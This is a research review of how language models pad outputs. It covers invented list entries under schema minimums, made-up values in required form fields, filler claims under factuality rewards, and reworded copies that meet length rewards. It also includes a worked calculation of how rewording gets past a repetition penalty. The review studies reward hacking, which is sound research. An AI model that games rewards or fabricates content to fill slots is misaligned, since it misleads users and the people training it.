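*SEIF* (2026), a method for training models to follow instructions, also supports treating this case as a conflict between instructions. One of its criteria for contradictory instructions is that they require items the model can't extract from the input while forbidding it to add outside knowledge. A request for three quotations from an email that contains only one fits this description. The model can supply three quotations or use only what the email contains, but it can't do both.

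The padding results also fit how models usually handle conflicting instructions. *ConInstruct* (2025) found that when a prompt contained only a few conflicts, models mostly satisfied some of the constraints, and that they followed later constraints more often than earlier ones. Barali and Paudel's prompts put the schema after the instruction, which may have favored the schema's minimum. *VCIFBench* (2026) gave models video-related instructions that they couldn't fully satisfy, and only 60 of 1,000 responses pointed out the conflict.

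The objection explains why the lists get longer, but not why the models don't mention the shortage. When shown a minimum, a model could write "none found" in the empty places or add a sentence after the list. Only 5.6% of outputs did this without also over-counting. Gemma 4 31B did it in 18.5% of cases, so at least some models can do it. Seven of the eight models also wrote shorter lists when the prompt added that fewer items were fine, so most can stop before over-counting. Whichever instruction deserves priority, a user who receives three entries has no way of knowing that two of them aren't requests.

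### How far the results reach

Each entry in Barali and Paudel's experiment was a single string, so they didn't test records with several fields, such as a medication with its dose and date. Real systems often extract such records, and a padded one would need a false value for each field. Barali and Paudel also selected documents to fill fixed groups based on how many items each contained, so the results don't show how often a real pipeline receives a document with too few items.

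Large minimums are rare, which limits the practical importance of the main numbers. Very few public schemas match the tests with k at 3 and 5. Developers are most likely to encounter a shown minimum of one, which had a smaller effect. Private schemas and prompts may differ.

The experiment also didn't test closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, although these do much of the extraction work in practice. The nearest evidence comes from a study that tested closed models on inputs containing nothing true to extract.

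### When the source has nothing to copy

In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) asked thirteen models questions that the input couldn't answer. One kind of input was a social media post with 12,400 likes and 870 replies but no reply text, and the models were asked what people thought of it. Another was a customer support ticket for a phone call that nobody had transcribed. Usman varied only the answer format, which was ordinary prose, a JSON form that accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, or a form with required fields and no such option. The last form included a sentiment chosen from a fixed set, a list with a minimum length, and a representative quotation.

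In its answers about the posts, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made up a reaction 2% of the time when writing prose and never when the form had an "insufficient evidence" option. When the form had required fields, it made one up in all 40 answers. Ten of the thirteen models made up a reaction every time on the required form. The other three were Anthropic's Claude models. Haiku 4.5 always refused to fill in the form, Opus 4.8 refused in 39 of 53 trials, and Sonnet 4.6 made up an answer in 90% of trials.

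Usman counts an output as a fabrication if it gives a concrete value for a field that the input can't support, so these rates cover more than list padding. In the ticket test, GPT-5.5 invented a sentiment in all 20 tickets, filled the list with invented complaints in 3 of 20, and never invented a quotation, writing "no quote available" instead. Barali and Paudel cite the 3 in 20 as a sign that closed models may pad less. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model and one kind of document, and Usman reports that the same model listed three themes from the replies to a post that had no replies.

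A text field leaves room to note that information is missing, but a field that accepts only "positive", "negative" or "mixed" doesn't. A list of strings can hold placeholders, which GPT-5.5 seems to have used on most tickets. The open-weight models rarely used such options. Usman ran five of them with a decoder that enforced the form but allowed "insufficient evidence" or a blank. In about 200 trials, none of them used either option for the sentiment, the themes or the quotation. They did so twelve times for a less important field, the level of controversy, after making up the rest.

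Usman also tested whether a written rule could override the form. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to infer sentiment reduced fabrication in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, the instruction made no difference for four of six models. Usman ran only ten trials per model, but the result agrees with Barali and Paudel's finding that a schema constraint often overrides a written instruction.

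### When the items come from memory

*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used no source document. Its 95 trivia questions had short, complete lists of answers, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, so each prompt for 25 answers left at least 15 slots that no new correct answer could fill.

Nearly every list went from correct answers to wrong ones to repeats. Asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model listed all eight, followed by Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno. It filled the remaining 12 places by repeating four of the last five names. Pluto and the asteroids are real bodies that orbit the sun but are not planets, though Ivgi and colleagues label them as hallucinations. These answers resemble "SUB TOTAL" on the receipt more than a made-up medication, since the model listed closely related real things before it started repeating itself.

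Ivgi and colleagues compared models of different sizes, mainly from the Pythia family, whose eight sizes were trained on the same data. Small models soon began to repeat themselves, while larger ones gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Longer training and training on instructions had similar effects. Random sampling at a higher temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common, also reduced repeats and increased wrong answers. So a setting that makes a padded list look more varied can also make it less accurate.

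The models still kept adding entries when the researchers removed the number 25 from the prompt, so the requested count wasn't the only cause of the long lists. In these lists, the larger Pythia models repeated fewer entries than the smaller ones (9.7 against 16.4 per list) but gave more wrong answers (6.2 against 2.9). Many of the models tested were older and had no instruction training, and such models tend to continue a text until they run out of space. Their results are better evidence for the order in which fillers appear than for how a minimum affects a current assistant.

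### When the prompt gives a wrong number

A stated count also affects tasks in which the model has to judge what qualifies as an item. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, used 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven known errors. Each prompt stated that the passage contained "exactly" a certain number of errors, which was two below or two above the known number.

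The error counts given in the two prompts differed by four. For four GPT and Claude models, the number of errors reported changed by 3.28 to 3.74, or 82–94% of that difference. For two Gemini models, it changed by about 0.2 or less. The Gemini models also reported too few errors whatever the prompt said, so their stable counts may reflect a tendency to write short lists rather than resistance to the number in the prompt.

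In one passage with four errors, GPT-4o found one when the prompt gave no number. When told there were six, it reported six: the error it had already found, four spaces before punctuation marks, and a correctly used article. Yang treats all five additions as inventions. But Claude Haiku 4.5 also reported stray spaces in a different passage, with no number in the prompt. The text the models received may have contained such spaces, which are common in datasets that separate words from punctuation. If so, GPT-4o was padding its list with trivial observations about real text.

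Stating a number could also shorten a list. With no number in the prompt, GPT-5.4 reported about seven errors too many on average. When the prompt overstated the count by two, the excess fell to exactly two. This shows how strongly a number can act as a target, even when the model's own estimate is higher. Yang's prompts stated an exact number, not a minimum, so the result doesn't show that minimums shorten lists.

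Giving models the true count made their lists the right length but not much more accurate. In a test on 83 passages, a score based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22, while a score that compared the actual corrections rose by 0.04. Yang notes that the experiment can't separate instruction following from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. For schemas, Barali and Paudel's comparison of minimums and maximums suggests that anchoring alone doesn't explain the effect. If models were drawn to any number they saw, a maximum of five should have lengthened short lists about as much as a minimum of five did, but it barely changed over-counting.

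### Real text, an invention or a repeat

Models seem to choose filler mostly based on what they have available. Most documents contain text that resembles the requested items. When Barali and Paudel asked for skills in a job ad and excluded tools and technologies, Olmo 3.1 32B found the one true skill and added Java, Python, React JS and Redux. Usman's posts included no replies, so a model could describe replies only by inventing them. When given no document, the models Ivgi and colleagues tested used related facts from memory for as long as they could.

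The kind of entry also matters, because asking for exact quotations encourages copying, while asking for summaries encourages new wording that may depart from the source. One case report in Barali and Paudel's data named three medications that the patient had taken. When asked for at least five, Ministral 3 14B listed those three and added a contrast agent and a sedative, each marked "if applicable". Both would be plausible in the procedures the report apparently described, but the report didn't mention the patient receiving either.

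Repeats become common when there are many places to fill. Barali and Paudel's lists had at most five forced slots, and showing a minimum raised repeats only slightly, from 12.5% of all entries with no count to 13.9%. In the trivia experiment, with at least 15 places to fill, even the larger models eventually ran out of other answers, and weaker models ran out sooner.

These explanations rest mostly on comparisons between experiments that used different models, tasks and scoring rules. No one has yet varied the amount of similar text, the kind of entry and the number of forced slots one at a time within a single set of documents. Barali and Paudel planned to measure how likely a model is to close its list at each point, which would show whether a minimum makes the model less likely to stop or more likely to choose particular fillers, but they left that analysis for later work.

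## Do models learn to pad when claims are rewarded in training?

The models in the list experiments padded because a prompt or a schema required a certain number of items. A training reward can have a more lasting effect, because it applies to every question the model practises on. Several teams have trained models with rewards that count supported claims, and some of the results suggest that the models learned to add safe claims nobody had asked for. But the one study that counted filler directly found about as much before training as after.

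The Leon Wildes answer, for example, comes from early training experiments by Chen and colleagues. The model wrote that details about his work were "not readily available" and then discussed immigration law, a topic on which it could give many correct facts.

### How Meta trained the model

Chen and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They had it write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions. The model wrote four answers to each question, a program scored them, and training made the above-average answers more likely. The model had no search engine, so every fact had to come from memory.

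The reward was smoothed precision plus optional bonuses for detail and relevance, weighted by λ and μ. To judge relevance, the starting model wrote its own answer to the question, then chose the better of that answer and the one being scored.

The researchers trained a separate model for each combination of terms to see what each term did. They tested the models on six sets of questions, using a different claim checker from the one used in training. The win rate is the share of questions on which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

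| Reward | λ | μ | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8 |
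| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Training on precision alone more than halved unsupported claims and added 6.5 supported ones, yet GPT-4o preferred the starting model's answers. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of reward hacking, in which some of the facts are less relevant to the question. This model's answers did not become less detailed, although they also report that training for factuality alone made answers much shorter. The smoothing may explain part of the difference, since it slightly favours longer answers.

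Adding the detail term raised supported claims to 38.3 and precision to 74.5%, even though one would expect a model that attempts more facts to make more mistakes. The win rate fell to 36.9%. The researchers found that the model had added general statements that were correct but less pertinent.

The counts fit that explanation. Compared with the precision-only model, this one wrote 8.3 more supported claims per answer and only 0.4 more unsupported ones. If these were added to the same answers, about 95% of the additions passed the check, compared with roughly three quarters of the claims in the precision-only model's answers. An 8-billion-parameter model working from memory is unlikely to have known eight more specific facts per question that well. General statements pass at about that rate, and adding them raises both precision and the claim count.

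Whether the detail term caused the change is less clear. With λ at 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds about 0.05. The precision-only model could therefore have gained nearly all of the same reward. The ablation reports one result per setting and no margins of error, so some of the gap between these two models may be due to chance.

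### What the relevance term did

With the relevance term and no detail term, the win rate rose to 54.4%, and precision was only 1.6 points lower than with the precision term alone. Chen and colleagues chose this version as their main model. Adding the detail term at its low weight gave 3.8 more supported claims and a win rate of 51.8%.

With the heavier detail weight, supported claims rose to 44.2 and the win rate fell to 45.7%. This fits the reward well, because when λ is 0.1, going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims adds about 0.04, while the drop in precision subtracts only about 0.01. The drop in relevance subtracts about another 0.01, estimated using GPT-4o's verdicts in place of the training judge's.

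However, the extra claims in this run look more like real attempts at facts than safe generalities. This run's model wrote 15.2 more supported claims and 6.2 more unsupported ones than the main model, so about 71% of the additions were supported, roughly the same share as in the rest of its answers. The judge may have judged the answers less favorably because of their errors or length rather than filler.

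The relevance term does not stop padding from raising the reward. Again using the evaluation results as stand-ins, the model trained on precision and detail would have scored about 0.82 under the full reward with λ at 0.01, even though its padded answers were worse. The model actually trained on that reward would have scored about 0.76.

The term probably works because training ranks only four answers to the same question at a time, so when their precision is similar, a bonus of 0.1 can decide which ones the model learns from. That could steer a model away from padding early on, but it would not necessarily stop a model that had already learned to pad.

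Even the main model still repeated itself in some answers. Chen and colleagues print its answer to "What is the Bellevue Hospital Center?" to show the improvement, and it does leave out the founder and the number of emergency visits that the starting model invented. But it gives both the founding year and the address twice, and it says several times that the hospital offers a wide range of services.

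On Factory-Hard, a set of especially difficult questions, the main model's supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2 per answer, while its win rate was 47.1%. Some of the new claims may be facts that the starting model knew but left out, as the researchers found in the Bellevue answer. Nobody has counted how many of the new claims are general statements.

### What a win rate can show about filler

The answers in the padded runs had become worse in some way that neither precision nor the claim count measures, but the win rate doesn't show how. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on pairs of answers of similar length, a method that didn't reward making more claims. Its precision rose to 67.8%, with 25.7 supported claims per answer, but its win rate was 37.8%, almost as low as that of the model trained on precision and detail. It may have padded too, or its answers may have become vague, badly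 organized or dull, and any of these could produce the same win rate.

The judge also doesn't check facts against evidence. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, won 68.0% of comparisons with the related Qwen 2.5 32B even though its precision was 13 points lower. A model can therefore lose comparisons because it stops making confident, made-up claims that had helped it win. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, citing cost.

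Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found a similar drop in quality in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. When they trained Qwen3 models with a reward based on VeriScore, the models' score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge compares whole answers, fell by 22.8%. It fell by only 1.4% with their own reward, which gives 1 to an answer that contains no contradictions with retrieved documents and 0 to any other. Filler can't raise this reward, because an added claim can turn a 1 into a 0 but can't turn a 0 into a 1. Models trained with it kept nearly all of their correct claims and dropped many false ones.

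The drop in AlpacaEval scores doesn't prove that the VeriScore-trained models padded. Chen, Asai and colleagues say that partial-credit rewards are vulnerable to stylistic biases and to noise in the search and checking steps. Either could make answers worse without adding filler.

### Counting the filler

Amatya and colleagues counted filler claims directly by applying their relevance filter to answers from models trained with each of the five methods, including Meta's. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

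Each method that gave long answers produced filler claims in 178 to 223 of its 490 biographies. The model trained with Meta's reward had the lowest count, 178 (36%). Among that model's biographies, the average reward rose with the number of filler claims. The Diego Suarez answer scored 0.93, while biographies from the same training run had an average precision of 0.36.

This shows that the reward does not penalize filler. To show that training causes filler, we would have to find that the trained models pad more than the untrained one. For each model, the table lists the average number of supported claims per answer and how many of those claims the relevance filter removed. FLAME and FactAlign train on stored answers that a program has ranked or labelled for factuality, while KnowRL rewards correct short answers and admissions of ignorance.

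| Model | Biographies: supported claims | Removed as irrelevant | General instructions: supported claims | Removed as irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 1.4 | 19.9 | 4.0 |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 0.9 | 18.2 | 3.7 |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 1.3 | 18.1 | 3.7 |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 1.3 | 20.8 | 3.9 |
| Meta's reward | 10.1 | 1.1 | 17.6 | 4.4 |

On biographies, the untrained model had the most filler, and removing irrelevant claims lowered its precision the most, by 6.8 points compared with 4.1 for the model trained on Meta's reward. On general instructions, the model trained on Meta's reward had the most filler, about 25% of supported claims compared with 20% for the untrained model. Removing irrelevant claims also lowered its precision the most, by 15.3 points compared with 12.7. This could be a small effect of training, but each method was trained only once, and a single difference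 of this size is weak evidence.

The similarity across methods also suggests that the models already padded before this training. KnowRL's reward was designed for short questions with known answers and gives no credit for supported claims in a biography, yet its biographies contained about as much filler as the others. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct seems to add background and loosely related facts whether or not it is rewarded for them.

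This doesn't contradict Meta's result, because the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues was much smaller. It was about a tenth as long and updated only a small set of added parameters, while the original run updated the whole model. Reinforcement learning barely changed the answers, with precision on biographies going from 0.353 after the first, supervised stage to 0.342 at the end. The reproduction therefore can't show how the reward would eventually change the answers.

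For the same reason, the reproduction provides little evidence about whether a relevance term works. The researchers left the term out of their first run by mistake, then repeated the training with it. The filter removed 1.1 supported claims per biography without the term and 1.0 with it. On general instructions, it removed 4.8 without the term and 4.4 with it. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the researchers found no measurable benefit at this scale.

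The filler counts are also uncertain, since the researchers' hand check confirmed only 55% of the filter's removals. The filter looks too strict even though their instructions favored agreeing with its removals, by telling them to choose "irrelevant" when unsure. The true number of filler claims is probably lower than the table shows, but the sample can't be used to calculate it exactly because it had equal numbers of each kind of label, regardless of how often each occurs.

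The filter also misses some padding. One biography contained two almost identical claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader. The claim checker counted both as supported, and the filter kept both because each is relevant.

### A count reward that didn't inflate the count

FactAlign also rewards the number of supported claims. It labels an answer as desirable if its F1@100 is above the model's own average. In a test on 190 questions, the starting model had about 31 supported claims per answer and an F1@100 of 0.41. Adding a claim with little more than a one-in-five chance of being supported would have raised that score, so the incentive to write more was strong.

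Amatya and colleagues found that the released FactAlign model made about 45 claims per answer, compared with 46 before training. Supported claims rose by 6% and unsupported ones fell by 19%. The claim checker was SAFE, which doesn't count irrelevant claims, so off-topic facts didn't increase the reward. FactAlign's original training also included general examples of preferred answers, which may have kept its style stable.

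When Amatya and colleagues retrained a smaller model without those general examples, average answer length fell from 705 to 593 words, while the number of claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. The share of answers that repeated a sentence three or more times fell from 33% to 19%, so the model wasn't meeting the target with exact repeats. But unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones, and F1@100 fell from 0.43 to 0.40.

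### Paying for as many claims as before

Researchers usually add a count to the reward because training for accuracy makes answers shorter. *Only Say What You Know* gives this as the reason for the detail and relevance terms in Meta's three-part reward, which it used to train a comparison model. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes the same problem in customer support. An agent rewarded only for precision can avoid unsupported statements by replying briefly, leaving parts of a request unanswered, or passing the customer to a human.

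Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, measured the shrinkage and tried to reverse it. They trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B. A long answer earned a reward of 1 if every claim in it was supported and 0 otherwise. A language model also judged how informative the answer was, and an answer that gave only the bare minimum lost up to 0.2.

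Training made answers more accurate but shorter. On questions about a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 47.1% to 79.4%, while claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On biographies, claims per answer fell from 16.6 to 8.0, partly because the trained model refused about 30% of the questions. The accuracy measure counts these refusals as correct.

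The penalty was too small to prevent this. A bare answer loses 0.2 whether or not it contains errors, so it still earns more on average than a rich answer if its chance of being flawless is more than 20 percentage points higher. Before training, 5% of Qwen3-4B's biographies were flawless. Even if none of its biographies had received the deduction, a bare one would have earned more on average once its chance of being flawless passed 25%.

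Wang and colleagues then tried two other ways to reward fuller answers. One gave credit when a judge found the new answer more informative than the original model's. This did not raise the number of claims much. The researchers suspect that the original answers contained so many errors that the judge kept preferring shorter answers, even though it was supposed to ignore accuracy.

The other was a claim-count ratio, the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. This did make answers longer late in training, but it also gave the lowest accuracy of the three approaches on all three sets of long-form questions.

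The ratio counts every claim, supported or not, and the accuracy score is all-or-nothing. Once an answer contains one error, it has lost the accuracy reward, so further errors carry no penalty, while each extra claim still raises the ratio. Accuracy fell, so at least some of the added material must have been wrong, although a model could have met the target with safe filler and kept its accuracy.

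The researchers checked the added claims for accuracy but not for value. The ratio would reward repeating a birthplace as much as adding a missing part of a career, and the published results don't separate the two. The experiment shows that rewarding claims brings back length and errors, but not how much of the extra length was filler.

### More claims, less of what the question needed

In *From Refuse to Richness*, the same group (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether extra claims covered what a question asked for. They had GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash list the points that a good answer to each question should contain, and a third model merged the lists. Coverage is a score from 0 to 1 based on how many of those points an answer includes, with most of the weight on the essential points.

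One study compared an all-or-nothing support reward with a version of Meta's reward, which adds a detail term and a relevance term, each with a weight of 0.1. Two small models were trained on each reward, and the results are averages over four sets of questions.

| Model | Reward | Answers with no unsupported claim | Coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
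| Qwen3-4B | Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 20.6% | 0.364 | 19.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support only | 51.2% | 0.163 | 8.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Support, detail and relevance | 49.6% | 0.223 | 8.9 |

After training with the detail and relevance terms, Qwen3-4B wrote 24% more claims than before and covered less of what the questions called for. This is better evidence of padding than a fall in win rate, because it measures missing content separately from style. It also shows that a relevance term doesn't guarantee coverage, since a judge can prefer an answer without noticing what is missing.

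Not all of the extra claims were filler. This model wrote 70% more claims than the support-only version and scored 25% higher on coverage, so some of the additions were points on the list. Others may have been useful facts missing from the list. Wang and colleagues didn't sort the remaining claims into useful details, repeats and off-topic facts, and their claim counts include unsupported statements.

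The DeepSeek model didn't pad; its answers shrank by more than half under both rewards, and the detail term restored almost none of the lost claims. Returning to 19.4 claims would have added at most about 0.08 to the reward through that term, while the rise in fully supported answers added about 0.3. Qwen3-4B was trained with the same reward weights and wrote more, so the formula alone isn't enough to predict whether a model will pad, shorten its answers or do neither.

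## What fills the gap when the minimum is on length or on graph edges?

A reward that counts supported claims encourages a model to write claims that are likely to pass a check. A model can meet a word minimum without adding claims, for instance by rewording a paragraph, writing a long description or checking its own work again. When the rule is that a graph must be connected, an extra edge only helps if it joins two parts that were separate.

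### Three ways to impose a length

The simplest way to get a minimum length is to ask for it in the prompt, but the model can still stop early. Developers can also add a length term to the training reward, which makes answers of the right length more likely.

The third way is to prevent the model from stopping. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and ends its answer with a special end-of-text token. Software can set that token's probability to zero until the output reaches a minimum length. This guarantees the length but doesn't supply any more content. If the end-of-text token was the most likely next token, the software has to pick one to which the model gave a lower probability. Barali and Paudel's enforced lists worked in a similar way.

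### When the prompt asks for more words

Models given a minimum list length often pad to reach it, but with long texts they often fall short. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 360 writing tasks in English and Chinese. It set an exact, maximum or minimum length, from 16 to 8,192 words (or characters, in Chinese), and scored compliance out of 100. Average scores for minimum lengths ranged from 63.0 for Mistral-7B to 97.0 for OpenAI's o3-mini. For exact lengths of 4,096 words or more, no model consistently scored above 40.

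At these lengths, some models ended the text early or refused the task, often claiming that they couldn't write so much. At 8,192 words, these made up more than 10% of responses on average.

One likely reason is that models are bad at counting their own words. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to report the length of their texts, they tended to overestimate the length of long texts that were too short. GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the word count given in the instruction even when its text had a different length. A model can easily detect that a list has one entry when the schema requires three, but a model that overestimates its word count has no cue to add filler.

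A harder test required at least 32,768 words, or about as many as the model's output limit allowed. Only seven models met the target even in the longest tenth of their outputs. The researchers had already removed outputs with repeated content by hand, so the result reflects the length models reached without obvious repetition.

LIFEBench measures length, not quality, so it can't show whether the longer texts were worth reading. It also covers only models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better. In a 2026 test described below, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote slightly more than requested when asked for stories of 8,000 to 12,000 words.

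### When training rewards length

In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. Another model, QwQ-32B, first estimated a suitable range of word counts for each request. The range was 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and 2,000 to 2,200 words for a request that said "at least 2,000 words". The reward therefore used a narrow target even when the request set only a minimum.

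A text within the range gets a length score of 1. The lower limit is a soft minimum, because a shorter text still scores its length divided by that limit. A longer text loses credit as it approaches the maximum output length. A 1,350-word answer to the request for 3,000 words scores 0.5, and repeating the whole answer in slightly different words would raise the score to 1.

Wu and colleagues note that a model can easily reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs, so they added a format score that penalizes overlapping passages. A third score, from a model trained on human preferences, measures the quality of the writing but doesn't check facts in detail. Training gives the three scores equal weight.

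Wu and colleagues rescale each score within the group of answers to the same request before averaging the scores. This prevents a score with larger numbers from dominating the average. But when all the answers in a group have similar length scores, the rescaling can make a small advantage in length count as much as a large advantage in writing quality.

Despite the penalties for overlapping sentences and word sequences, the trained model sometimes met the length requirement by inserting slightly altered copies of earlier passages. It also learned to use stock openings such as "Early morning..." and unnecessarily sophisticated words, both of which raised its writing score. Wu and colleagues added stronger repetition detection, which they say greatly reduced the most common tricks but did not eliminate them. They don't say how many texts contained reworded copies, so this is good evidence that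 the padding occurs, but it doesn't show how often.

### Does quality fall as the requested length grows?

In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model, POLARIS-9B, to write stories. They compared the quality and length of its stories with those of other models on 180 prompts that asked for between 1,000 and 12,000 words. GPT-5.4 scored each story without seeing the requested length. It awarded up to 100 points for strengths such as plot and character, plus a possible small bonus, and deducted points for faults such as incoherence and generic language, so a bad story could score below zero. The length ratio in the table is words written divided by words requested.

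| Writer | Quality, 1,000–2,000 words | Quality, 8,000–12,000 words | Length ratio, 1,000–2,000 words | Length ratio, 8,000–12,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 66.4 | 71.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.6 | 59.5 | 1.52 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.5 | 52.7 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| POLARIS-9B | 57.7 | 44.1 | 1.09 | 0.72 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.0 | 47.1 | 1.01 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.9 | −11.8 | 1.06 | 0.88 |
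| LongWriter-Zero-32B | 10.4 | −41.2 | 2.55 | 1.03 |

The human stories scored no worse at the longest lengths, so the scoring doesn't simply penalize long texts. Every model in the table scored lower on long requests than on short ones. Gemma 4 31B kept most of its quality by writing about a third of the requested length. Qwen3.5-9B, the base model for POLARIS-9B, came much closer to the requested length, but its quality fell sharply.

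The fall in quality doesn't measure how much of a story is filler. Part of Qwen3.5-9B's fall came from incoherence, such as contradictions and confused points of view. Its average deduction for incoherence rose from 13.0 points on requests for up to 4,000 words to 22.4 points on the longest requests. These errors may come from failed attempts at substantive chapters rather than from padding.

LongWriter-Zero-32B is the clearest case of padding. Rajendhran and colleagues found that it wrote far too much and repeated itself heavily. It seems to have written about the same amount whether the prompt asked for 2,500 words or 10,000. Multiplying each length ratio by the middle of the requested range gives roughly 9,000 to 10,500 words for every range above 2,000 words. Its ratio of 1.03 on the longest requests is therefore probably a coincidence rather than a sign of good length control.

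The two teams disagree about how good LongWriter-Zero is. Wu and colleagues report a score of 8.4 out of 10 on the literature and art section of WritingBench, a writing test, while Rajendhran and colleagues report 4.6 on that section's English prompts. The teams used different judges. Wu and colleagues used a small critic model and admit that certain words or sentences may skew its scores, though human annotators in their study also rated LongWriter-Zero highly. Rajendhran and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both teams found that LongWriter-Zero repeats itself.

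### Why rewording gets past a repetition penalty

When Rajendhran and colleagues designed the reward for POLARIS-9B, they first had to deal with stories that were too short. A short story gives the judge fewer sentences to fault, so it can get an inflated score. Precision has the same weakness when used alone, because an answer with one safe fact scores well.

Their reward includes both hard and soft minimums. A text of fewer than 150 words, or one that is mostly blank space, gets no credit for quality and a penalty of 1. The other limits depend on the requested length. For a 4,000-word request, a story below 680 words also gets no credit for quality, and any story below 3,400 words gets a length penalty. The total is then multiplied by the square root of the share of the requested length that the model wrote, with a floor of 0.15. The researchers chose this gentle scaling because a dominant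 length penalty often made training unstable.

A separate penalty for repeated four-word sequences, repeats close together and duplicate lines works well against exact copies. Suppose a model has a good 2,000-word story but the prompt asks for 4,000 words. It can submit the short story, paste the story in twice, or add a reworded copy that shares few four-word sequences with the original. The table shows the results of the published formula for each option, assuming the judge gives all three a quality score of 54 out of 108, about the average for POLARIS-9B. The result for the pasted copy also assumes that half the four-word sequences and half the lines count as repeats.

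| Output | Reward |
|---|---|
| The 2,000-word story | 0.12 |
| The story pasted in twice | −0.42 |
| The story followed by a reworded copy | 0.50 |

Pasting the story in twice earns less than submitting it short, even if the judge doesn't notice. A reworded copy avoids the repetition penalty, so only the judge can penalize it. A real judge would probably mark the third text down for bloat, but it would have to deduct about 41 of the 54 points before the short story earned more.

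This calculation predicts the reworded copies in LongWriter-Zero's output. Word-matching penalties fall more heavily on exact repetition, so a model can reach the target length with a smaller penalty by rewording. Detecting rewording requires comparing the meaning of passages, which is harder and less reliable than matching words.

POLARIS-9B did not overrun on long requests. When asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, it wrote 72% of the requested length, although its training stories had no more than 4,000 words. This doesn't show that the repetition penalty works, because Rajendhran and colleagues used the same penalties in all their reinforcement-learning runs and did not test them separately. During training, they also showed POLARIS-9B a human-written story alongside its own attempts, which may have helped too.

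### Longer reasoning in mathematics

Extra length is easier to justify when a model is solving a math problem, because it can use the space to check its work. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on math problems without feedback on which answers were right. One part of the reward checked that the final answer was a valid mathematical expression in the required format. The other part depended on length and, with the default setting, rose to 1 at half the maximum length, then fell to −1 at the maximum.

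With this method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on three tests rose from 36.6% to 56.8%, higher than the 53.0% reached by a version trained on correct answers. The researchers checked for repetition by measuring the longest passage that appeared more than once in each answer. Repetition was high at the start of training, mainly because the model wrote its answer marker over and over, but it dropped after about 15 steps and stayed low.

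The length reward doesn't explain that drop, because repetition fell just as quickly in the run that rewarded only correct answers. Both models were learning the answer format. The result suggests, however, that this length reward didn't bring exact repetition back, even when answers grew by 14% later in training. The measure finds only exact copies, so it would miss most of the reworded passages that LongWriter-Zero produced.

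Some of the added length seems to have been useful. As answers grew, accuracy improved by 10.5%, and the model used more words such as "wait", "check" and "alternatively". But Xin and colleagues warn that using more of these words doesn't always mean better reasoning. On hard problems, the model sometimes kept switching approaches without finishing any, and sometimes it repeated phrases in ways that may have exploited the length reward.

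The paper includes one such answer, to a problem about two dog walkers with 16 and 12 dogs. The problem asks for a number x that makes the ratio of their pay the same under two different changes. The model wrongly set both new ratios equal to the original one, which gives x = 0, a value the problem rules out. It flagged the contradiction, wrote that it would solve the problem step by step again, and then went through the same equations twice more with the same result. Every line looks like reasoning, but the repeated attempts add nothing. Setting the two new ratios equal gives x = 5.

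Xin and colleagues also tried an earlier reward design that gives 1 for a correct answer plus the answer's length as a share of the maximum, with no penalty for long answers. Answers grew much longer, and by step 54, 52.9% of them were hitting the length limit and being cut off. Accuracy fell sharply because a cut-off answer often has no conclusion.

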